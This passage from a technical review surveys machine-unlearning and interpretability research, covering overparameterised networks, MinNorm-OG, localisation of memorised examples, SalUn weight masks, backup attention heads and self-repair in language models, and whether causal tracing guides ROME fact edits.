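Overparameterised networks usually came closest to the ideal combination of successful unlearning and low error on test images. They also improved the most. Before unlearning, these networks have almost no loss on the forget images and a much higher loss on test images from the same classes, so an attacker can easily tell the two apart. Unlearning reduced this gap with an acceptable drop in accuracy. Underparameterised networks improved little on either goal.

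There were two exceptions. Some narrow networks scored well on privacy after unlearning, but only because they had memorised little beforehand. L1-sparsity also failed at bias removal in wide networks. A wide network can fit the retain set perfectly and still memorise every forget image, so training on the retain set alone does little to change its predictions.

Alon and Dar explain the advantage of width through decision regions, the parts of the space of possible images that a network assigns to each class. They took 300 flat slices through this space, each passing through one forget image and two retained ones, and tested 2,500 points on each slice before and after unlearning. For bias removal, the predicted class should ideally change near forget images and stay the same everywhere else. Wide networks usually came closer to this than narrow ones, again provided the method used the forget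 set. Wide networks seem able to change their predictions in a small region without disturbing the rest.

These measurements don't show whether the information has left the weights. One would also expect a precise local change from suppression, as in the edited four-weight network. The bias-removal goal also differs from matching a retrained network. It rewards misclassifying every forget image, but a network that had never trained on those images would still classify many of them correctly. Alon and Dar did not look for the examples in the networks' activations or test whether further training brought them back.

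### When fitting the retained data is not enough

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) gives a more general reason for the failure of L1-sparsity. Suppose a network fits every training example exactly. It already has the lowest possible loss on the retain set, so minimising that loss can't distinguish it from a network that never saw the forget set. The gradients of the loss are also zero on both sets. Block and colleagues prove that an update built from these gradients only adds whatever random noise the method includes, whether the update is meant to lower the retain loss, raise the forget loss or do both.

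A linear model with three weights is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Suppose the retained example has input (1, 1, 0) and answer 2, and the forget example has input (0, 1, 0) and answer 3. Gradient descent from zero ends at the weights (−1, 3, 0), which fit both examples exactly. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the retained example alone. There are infinitely many of these, including the original weights.

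Block and colleagues therefore define the unlearned model as the simplest one that fits the retain set. One natural measure of simplicity is the sum of squared weights, with smaller sums being simpler. In the example, this gives weights of (1, 1, 0), which gradient descent from zero would also have reached by training on the retained example alone. The unlearned model outputs 1 for the forgotten input instead of 3.

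This case also bears on localisation, because a training example can affect weights that the network doesn't use to process that example. The forgotten input has a zero in first place, so w₁ doesn't affect the model's answer to it. Yet removing the forget example changes w₁ from −1 to 1, because training had lowered w₁ to offset the large w₂ that the forget example required. Changing w₂ alone couldn't remove the forget example's influence, since keeping the retained answer at 2 would mean leaving w₂ at 3.

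To find the simplest model without retraining from scratch, Block and colleagues use the gradients of the network's outputs instead of the gradients of its loss. An output's gradient describes how the output would change if each weight moved, and it is usually not zero even when the loss is. Their algorithm, MinNorm-OG, repeats two steps:

1. Find the change to the weights that makes them smallest overall, allowing only changes at right angles to the output gradients of a sample of retained examples. Small changes of this kind leave the retained outputs almost unaffected. A penalty discourages large changes, for which this approximation fails.
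2. Train briefly on the retain set to repair any errors.

In the linear example, the gradient of the retained output is (1, 1, 0). The change (2, −2, 0) is at right angles to this gradient and takes (−1, 3, 0) to (1, 1, 0) in a single step.

This theory is consistent with Alon and Dar's results, in which gradient-based methods did change wide networks. Their networks only had to classify nearly all training images correctly. The standard classification loss never quite reaches zero, so small gradients remain, and random labelling creates large new ones by changing the target labels.

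In one of the small problems Block and colleagues used to test MinNorm-OG, a network had learned a sine curve along with some false points, which formed the forget set. After 100 passes through the data, the largest gap between the network's output and the true curve was typically 1.07 with MinNorm-OG and 1.85 with further training on the retain set. Raising the loss on the forget set produced a gap of 27.7, because it also damaged the curve far from the false points.

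In another test, they trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s by shape, then removed the examples that made shape necessary. Colour alone gave the answer in the remaining examples (the retain set), so a network trained only on those would have learned to use colour. With 1 per cent of the retain set and five passes, the typical MinNorm-OG network had switched to colour completely. The typical SCRUB network followed colour on 80 per cent of images after five passes and matched MinNorm-OG after ten.

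The mathematical guarantees cover linear models, linear networks of any depth and networks with one hidden layer, but not deep nonlinear classifiers. For networks with one hidden layer, the method measures simplicity by the number of active neurons. It first sets some neurons' outgoing weights to zero but leaves their incoming weights in place. Leftover weights of this kind sped up relearning in the two-layer network described earlier. Block and colleagues add a step that deletes these incoming weights too, and conclude that no trace of the forget set remains. That conclusion seems too strong, because the surviving neurons keep incoming weights that the network learned from all the data, including the forget set.

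### Do memorised examples have their own weights?

Removal would be much easier if each memorised example were stored in a few weights of its own. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked for such weights in three kinds of image classifier. They gave wrong labels to a random tenth of the training images. A network can reproduce those labels only by memorising them.

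Maini and colleagues found no evidence for earlier researchers' conclusion that memorisation happens in the last few layers. In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the images contributed about as much to the gradient as the other nine tenths together, and the two contributions pointed in nearly opposite directions. They also replaced single layers of a trained network with the same layers from earlier in training, before the network had memorised the wrong labels. Doing this to the final layers had little effect on how many wrong labels the network could reproduce.

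They then reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them. If the wrong labels don't return, the test is inconclusive, because the reset layer may have held them or retraining may just have found a different solution.

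The results were different for individual channels. For each image, Maini and colleagues searched for the most influential channels and switched them off one after another until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 channels on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90 per cent of mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. The channels behind a wrong label were scattered over many layers, and switching them off harmed predictions on other images less than switching off the channels behind a correct label.

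This is localisation by ablation, which doesn't establish that the memory was stored only in those five channels. A wrong label may be easy to remove because the rest of the network already favours the right one, as in Merullo and colleagues' image classifier. Ablating a few channels could then change the prediction even if traces of the wrong label remained elsewhere in the network.

In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) tried to use these channels for unlearning. They ran the search on each image in a forget set of several thousand, reset all the channels it found, which held about 16 per cent of the network's weights, and retrained them on the retain set. Accuracy on the forget set was still 13 percentage points higher than in a network retrained without it, so resetting the channels was not enough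 to unlearn the images.

Their own method scores each weight by its size multiplied by its gradient on the forget set, then selects whole channels with high scores. When it changed the same share of weights, it reduced the excess accuracy to 3 points, compared with 9 when they chose channels at random in the same layers. When it changed 30 per cent of the weights, it came within half a point of the retrained network, though accuracy on test images was about 2 points lower. The choice of weights clearly mattered here, but the method had to change a large part of the network.

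### Giving memorisation a place during training

Maini and colleagues also tried choosing in advance which neurons should memorise. In their method, example-tied dropout, some neurons in each layer are always active. Each training example also has a small fixed set of extra neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that example. The always-active neurons learn from every image, so they tend to learn general patterns, while the extra neurons can learn what is peculiar to their example. After training, the engineer switches off all the extra neurons.

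| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before and after (%) | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images, before and after (%) | Test accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |

Test accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets. Most of the supposedly correct labels that the network no longer reproduced belonged to images that were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset, so it had probably memorised those labels too. Neither ordinary dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, nor a sparser network prevented memorisation. On CIFAR-10, with either method, the network still reproduced more than 99 per cent of the wrong labels.

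Extra capacity made removal less complete in this experiment. When Maini and colleagues raised the proportion of always-active neurons from 10 to 60 per cent, using the larger of two allowances of extra neurons, the proportion of wrong labels that survived removal rose from 2.8 to 6.9 per cent. These shared neurons had more capacity to memorise. Scale may have a different effect in language models that confine knowledge during pretraining.

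### Choosing which weights to change

SalUn relies on the idea that the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set are the right ones to change. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested this by removing whole classes from ResNet-18. They allowed changes to the half of the weights selected by SalUn's saliency mask, to a random half, or to all the weights, and kept everything else the same. All three versions completely stopped predicting the forgotten class.

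The class was still easy to find inside the networks. Habbati and colleagues averaged the final activations for five images of the forgotten class and checked whether other images of that class lay closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. On CIFAR-10, this recovered 93.2 per cent of the images with SalUn's mask, 93.9 per cent with a random mask and 93.6 per cent with no mask. For a network retrained without the class, the figure was 41.5 per cent. Choosing weights by gradient therefore made no useful difference to how much of the class could be recovered. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues found an advantage over random choices, but they removed only some of the images from a class, reset the chosen weights and measured only the networks' outputs.

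Habbati and colleagues attribute their result partly to where the gradients are. About 92 per cent of the squared gradient on the forgotten class lay in the last two of the network's four blocks and the final classifier, so any mask would direct most of the change there. But those parts also contain most of the weights, so the gradient is only mildly concentrated. The last block and the classifier alone hold about 75 per cent of the weights and about 83 per cent of the squared gradient. The gradient that SalUn follows during unlearning is more concentrated, with about 99 per cent in the last two blocks and the classifier.

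Habbati and colleagues also describe the masks for different classes as "highly overlapping", but their figures don't support this. Two random halves of a network would share 50 per cent of their weights, and the masks for two CIFAR-10 classes shared about 57 per cent. A mask computed from the retained images overlapped with a class's mask by about the same amount, which they take as a sign that the masks are not specific to a class. But an overlap so close to chance could also mean that each class has largely its own high-gradient weights. The success of random masks is much better evidence that the choice of mask doesn't matter.

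Habbati and colleagues also tested whether removal required changing the late layers. They froze the last block and the classifier, and trained only the remaining quarter of the weights, in the earlier layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 per cent. As in the four-weight network, edits in very different places could remove the output.

They then examined the activations with the five-image test and with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations using labelled images of every class.

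| Network | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 (%) | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 (%) | Five-image test, CIFAR-10 (%) | Five-image test, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 98.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Only early layers changed | 96.8 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 91.8 | 87.4 | 41.5 | 25.5 |

The probe identified the class in more than 87 per cent of cases even in a network that had never trained on it, because features learned from other classes were enough to distinguish it. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network has kept a class, and only the gap of about 5 points above the retrained network suggests that something remained. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are more finely divided, SalUn matched the retrained network exactly on the five-image test but kept that gap on the probe. An evaluator who ran only the five-image test would have concluded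 that SalUn had erased the class.

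## Backup attention heads: what happens when part of a circuit is removed

Researchers have looked for spare copies most thoroughly using a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. When they ablated the heads that supplied the answer, other heads supplied it instead, in the same run and without retraining.

### The indirect object identification circuit

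The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Predicting it is called indirect object identification, and amounts to choosing the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the attention heads that perform this task in GPT-2 small.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured success by the margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

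A head's attention to an earlier token sets how much information it takes from that token. The 26 heads in the circuit work in three main steps:

1. Several heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Four later heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

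The circuit also has two negative name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the loss when it is wrong.

To check whether they had missed any name-movers, they ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to give but keeps the information that a name should come next. The margin fell by only 5 per cent.

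Other heads had changed their outputs to compensate. Wang and colleagues picked out eight of them as backup name-movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight closely resembled the original name-movers, while the rest behaved in more varied ways, such as copying both names equally. The negative name-movers also pushed less against "Mary", and one of them began to favour it.

### Why testing one head at a time misses backups

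In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a single sentence template, setting the ablated heads' outputs to zero. With no heads ablated, the margin was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the drops in margin when ablated separately | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

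Neither group looks important when removed alone, but removing both groups cuts the margin in half. Testing the groups separately therefore understates their joint effect, as it does with duplicate weights in pruning. With all 11 heads removed, the network still scored the correct name above the incorrect one in 71 per cent of prompts, so these heads do not account for all of its ability.

Gradients can miss a backup too, as Gong and colleagues prove with a small example. Suppose the output is

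p + (1 − p)b

Here p is the name-mover's contribution and b is the backup's activation, and both equal 1 in the intact network. The output is then 1 whatever the value of b, so deleting the backup does not change it and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same would be true of a head with no connection to the output. But if p falls to 0, the output equals b, and deleting the backup takes it from 1 to 0. Tests of the backup's activation, gradient or ablation effect in the intact network could not have revealed that the output depends on the backup when p is 0.

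The account of GPT-2 small was still incomplete after the backups were found. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect their 26-head circuit and the full model differently. The sets they found usually mixed heads from several categories, and the worst left a gap of 3.09 between the two margins, 87 per cent of the original margin.

### Scoring heads after the main ones are gone

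Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, looks for heads that become more important once the main heads are missing. It has four steps:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact network and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the three name-movers together and take the resulting output as a new baseline.
3. With the name-movers still ablated, ablate each candidate again and measure the change from the new baseline.
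4. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 3, and rank the heads by the result.

The method measures the size of an output change as the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, weighting each token by its probability in the intact network. Raising every logit equally counts as no change, because it leaves the probabilities the same. The experimenter doesn't need to provide the right answer, but does have to specify the main heads.

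Gong and colleagues tested whether this ranking put the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. They summarised each ranking by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | State of the network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
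| Ablating one head at a time | Intact | 0.603 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Intact | 0.581 to 0.665 |
| Ablating one head at a time | Name-movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, compared | 0.941 |
| Similarity to the name-movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |

An AUC of 0.941 means that the method ordered about 1,001 of the 1,064 possible pairs correctly. But only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups, and only about six of the top twenty were. Some of the others may be backups that Wang and colleagues' cut-off excluded.

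The last row of the table weakens the claim that backups are invisible in the intact network. That method ranks heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name-movers, and it does almost as well without ablating anything. Unlike the other intact-network methods, it requires knowing which heads are the name-movers. Once an experimenter knows which heads perform a task, looking for heads with similar activity may be a low-compute way to find candidate backups.

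The test also favours conditional co-ablation somewhat, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the same three name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any heads. It contained five heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it, but contribute little in the intact network. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.983 on this list, and single ablation reached 0.444.

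The result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in output. The average AUC fell to about 0.40 when they removed these sets instead of the name-movers.

They also tested whether the backups' response kept the margin up. After ablating the name-movers, they held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they instead held the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. Holding random heads lowered it by an average of 0.27.

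The evidence from other networks is more limited, because nobody has published a comparable list of backups for them. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated four heads that help to continue repeated sequences, then also ablated ten more chosen by their method. Removing the extra heads did more damage than removing random ones in every model. On average, however, removing the heads chosen by one gradient method that uses only the intact network did slightly more damage.

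### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, since a network that loses random parts during training might learn to cope with missing ones. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

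They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. In most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, although it would be expected to lower it by at least that much because later layers also lose an input.

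Two changes in later layers explained the difference. Another attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that regrew its heads. Some late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit. The MLP layers' share of this recovery grew with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it.

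Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families to look for the same effect in ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the answer's logit rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to two mechanisms, neither of which requires a spare copy of the head.

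The simpler mechanism is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream slightly, so LayerNorm scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the ablation increases the scaling by 2 per cent. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

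Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, measured on the tokens where the head contributes most. The size of this artefact depends on the kind of ablation. They advise against setting a head's output to zero because doing so can change the size of the residual stream considerably.

The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If an experimenter ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting. The logit falls by only 0.3, so the other 0.7 is counted as repair, even though the neuron never supplied the answer.

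A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, offset at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases tested. But the neurons responsible varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons for more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

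### Counterweights that were already at work

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact network. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, before and after removal. In that comparison, a component that switches on when part of the circuit is removed can look the same as one that always responds in proportion to its input.

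They therefore vary the strength of the removed signal continuously. They take pairs of prompts that differ only in what makes the answer change, such as two sentences with the names exchanged. If a is a component's activation on the current prompt and a′ its activation on the partner, they set the component to

½(1 + λ)a + ½(1 − λ)a′

The number λ sets the component's activation. At +1 the activation is normal, at −1 it is the one that belongs to the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between the two and favours neither answer.

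Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter doesn't control the dose. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the output of one name-mover head with its average, the typical dose was close to 0. But for 40 per cent of prompt pairs, the dose was below −1 or above +1, so the replacement pushed the head beyond both of its natural activations.

At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct answer. They found that the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

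contribution = c + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if the slope γ is negative, meaning that it contributes more as the upstream signal weakens. They call it a relay if γ is positive, because it passes the signal on.

In their main experiment, four language models from different developers judged whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. They chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion may differ elsewhere in the networks.

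One neuron in Mistral 7B has c and γ both close to −0.4. Its contribution is about −0.8 in the intact network and −0.4 at a dose of 0. A researcher who ablated the upstream neurons would see the contribution rise by 0.4 and might call that compensation, although the neuron would still be pushing against the correct verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at the test doses, depending on the model. A slight curve predicted these points even better, so the exact form of the response is uncertain, but the evidence that it is gradual is much stronger than the evidence that it is linear.

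They then applied the method to the circuit in GPT-2 small, varying the dose on two of the three name-movers. Ten of the circuit's heads lie in later layers, where the change could affect them. Seven of these had a reliable, roughly linear response, and all seven were counterweights. A negative name-mover that earlier research had found to suppress whichever token the model is about to predict had the steepest slope, −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13.

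### How much redundancy is left

The word "counterweight" describes only a slope, so it covers two kinds of behaviour. A head that contributes −0.2 − 0.4λ goes from −0.6 in the intact network (λ = 1) to −0.2 at a dose of 0, so it still opposes the correct name, but less strongly. A head that contributes 0.3 − 0.1λ goes from 0.2 to 0.3, so it always supports the correct name and does so more strongly when the name-movers fail. This second head needs some way of finding and copying the right name, whether or not its response is gradual.

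Both kinds of behaviour seem to occur in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues added up each group of heads' direct contributions to the margin before and after ablating the name-movers.

| Heads | Intact | Name-movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.17. As a group, the backups already pushed the output towards the correct name, and that push roughly tripled, so their gain wasn't just a loss of opposition. The other heads, which include the negative name-movers, had on balance pushed it away from the correct name, and much of their gain fits the counterweight explanation well.

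Gong and colleagues also reduced the name-movers' outputs in steps of a quarter. The backups' outputs grew by about 4, 8, 11 and 15 per cent, with no sign of a threshold. This supports Ahmad and colleagues' view that backups are already active before anything fails. It is also consistent with redundancy, since two components that share a function can adjust to each other smoothly.

The counterweight experiment covers the backups only partly. Four of the eight followed the straight-line rule, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Two showed no measurable response, and the other two were in the same layer as the altered name-movers, where the change couldn't reach them. Of the four backups that most resembled name-movers, only one followed the rule, and its slope was among the weakest. One of the two unresponsive backups had tripled its direct contribution, from 0.07 to 0.21, when Gong and colleagues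 ablated all three name-movers. Ahmad and colleagues left the third name-mover working and measured contribution differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

Rushing and Nanda report more direct evidence that the backups can copy names themselves. These heads also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation, and they start to do so in the test sentences when given the residual stream that the name-movers normally receive. Rescaling explains little of their response to ablation. When Gong and colleagues fixed the LayerNorm scaling at its values from the intact model, the backups kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance.

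A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is irrelevant. The name-movers supply most of the margin directly, yet ablating all three hardly reduces it. Someone who wanted to remove this ability would also have to ablate the backups, and even then half the margin would remain.

A recovered output is poor evidence of a second copy, because rescaling, or other components opposing the answer less, can also restore the output. A better test is to find which components changed, check whether they supported the answer or only stopped opposing it, and then prevent them from changing.

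Even a true backup head may not mean that the model stores a fact twice. The name "Mary" is in the prompt, so the heads in GPT-2 small duplicate an operation rather than a stored fact. The prompts in McGrath and colleagues' experiment required remembered facts, but some of the layers that compensated for one another were attention layers, which move information between tokens. A fact stored once in an early layer could reach the output through either of two later attention layers, and erasing it from that early layer would then stop it from reaching the output through either one.

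## Editing facts in language models: does tracing find the place to edit?

Erasing a fact from a language model at its source requires first finding where it is stored. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents one method for finding that place, causal tracing, and another for rewriting the fact there. The rewriting usually succeeds in making the model give the new answer, but later experiments showed that it can work just as well in layers where tracing finds little.

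### Tracing one fact

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. This model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" with "Paris". To trace the fact, an experimenter runs the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model the normal prompt and records all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input representations of the tokens in "Eiffel Tower". The model loses information about which landmark the prompt is about, and "Paris" becomes less likely.
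3. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but sets one internal state, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect of a state is the probability of "Paris" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows which states can bring the answer back.

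Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of only MLP layers or only attention layers, several adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers.

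They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network respond to the subject by adding facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the answer to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a trace shows where training happened to store a fact, but an editor might be able to store a new one in a different middle layer.

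The layer that tracing identifies can change with the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower fact to layer 16 with the prompt above, to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". They traced two prompts about Seattle's Space Needle to layers 18 and 14. But when they translated the residual stream into words after each layer, "Seattle" was already among the ten likeliest tokens at layer 3 for one prompt and layer 2 for the other. These cases are hand-picked, but they show that tracing a fact and reading it from the residual stream can point to very different layers.

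### Rewriting one weight matrix

Rank-one model editing (ROME) changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. This matrix, W, turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat it as a memory in which a pattern of activations, k, is a key that retrieves the output Wk.

Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The editor first needs the tower's key, k\*, and gets it by averaging the activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over 50 short random introductions. Next, the editor uses gradient descent to find an output, v\*, that makes the rest of the model answer "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The new matrix is then

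Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. The matrix C records how strongly keys from ordinary Wikipedia text use each direction, so multiplying by its inverse steers the change towards directions that other text seldom uses. The denominator scales the change so that the edited layer outputs exactly v\* for the tower's key.

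Any other key k receives a share of the change equal to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk divided by the same denominator. Suppose keys have only two dimensions and ordinary text uses the first far more, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k\* is (1, 1), a key of (1, 0) receives 0.01/1.01, or about 1 per cent, of the change. Without C, that key would receive half.

The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. In GPT-2 XL, 8,000 numbers specify the change, which stays within one layer but generally alters all of the roughly 10 million weights in the edited matrix.

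In a test on 10,000 facts, ROME raised the share of prompts that produced the desired answer from 22.2 to 99.8 per cent. Occasionally, a single edit severely damages the model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, perplexity rose fiftyfold, and the denominator in the formula was about a thousand times outside its normal range. Earlier researchers had found this failure in edits where the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt.

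Even a successful edit may not simply replace the old fact with a new one. Benz and colleagues edited layer 17 of a model to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. In the original model, the first token related to South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39. In the edited model, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. They take this as a sign that the model handles the inserted answer differently from a fact it learned in training.

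### Do stronger traces mean better edits?

Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun tested the link between tracing and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that the model could already complete correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one to insert. They edited each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time. They measured each edit's success as the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise, and compared it with the fact's tracing effect at the same layer.

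At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were very slightly harder to edit. In most layers it was close to zero. The researchers also measured how much of the variation in editing success they could predict from the layer, the tracing effect, or both. They repeated this for other editing tasks and for ordinary fine-tuning (further training) restricted to one layer.

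| Task | Method | Layer alone (%) | Tracing alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Insert a false answer | Fine-tuning | 75.6 | 6.2 | 75.8 |
| Make the true answer unlikely | ROME | 85.7 | 1.9 | 85.8 |
| Make the true answer unlikely | Fine-tuning | 64.3 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Give the true answer despite noise | ROME | 42.2 | 0.4 | 42.5 |
| Give the true answer despite noise | Fine-tuning | 69.7 | 10.4 | 72.4 |

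The 94.7 per cent figure probably exaggerates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. ROME changes a layer's output at the subject's token, and no attention layer follows the last layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt. Much of the 94.7 per cent may come from this one layer, where the method could hardly work. Because success was so high at the other layers, tracing had little variation left to explain.

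On reworded prompts, the layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, which left more for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect raised the share explained to only 30.3 per cent. The evidence that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer is therefore stronger than the evidence that the choice of layer accounts for nearly all the variation.

Tracing helped most when the editing task closely resembled tracing. In "fact forcing", the editor gives the model the same noisy subject as in the corrupted run and trains it to produce the true answer. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect explained an extra 2.7 percentage points of the variation for edits to one layer and 3.2 points for edits to five. But nobody needs to make this edit in practice, and always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the traces to choose one.

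Making the true answer unlikely is the task closest to removal, and tracing added almost nothing there. But the researchers scored it by the model's outputs, so they tested suppression and did not establish whether tracing could guide erasure.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

An edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers add to the residual stream. ROME makes this easy because it searches for an output from the edited layer that produces the new answer once the rest of the model has run. If layers 12 to 16 supply "Paris", a large enough push towards "Rome" from layer 8 or layer 20 can still make the model answer "Rome". Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

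Redundancy is another possible explanation. If a fact were spread thinly over most layers, an edit to any of them would affect part of it. The researchers tested this on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three other layers reached half the peak effect. The choice of layer alone explained 92.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success on these facts, and adding the tracing effect raised that only to 92.9 per cent.

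That counts against redundancy as the main explanation, because tracing is fairly well suited to finding duplicates. The noise disables every copy of a fact at once, so restoring any one working copy should recover some of the correct answer's probability.

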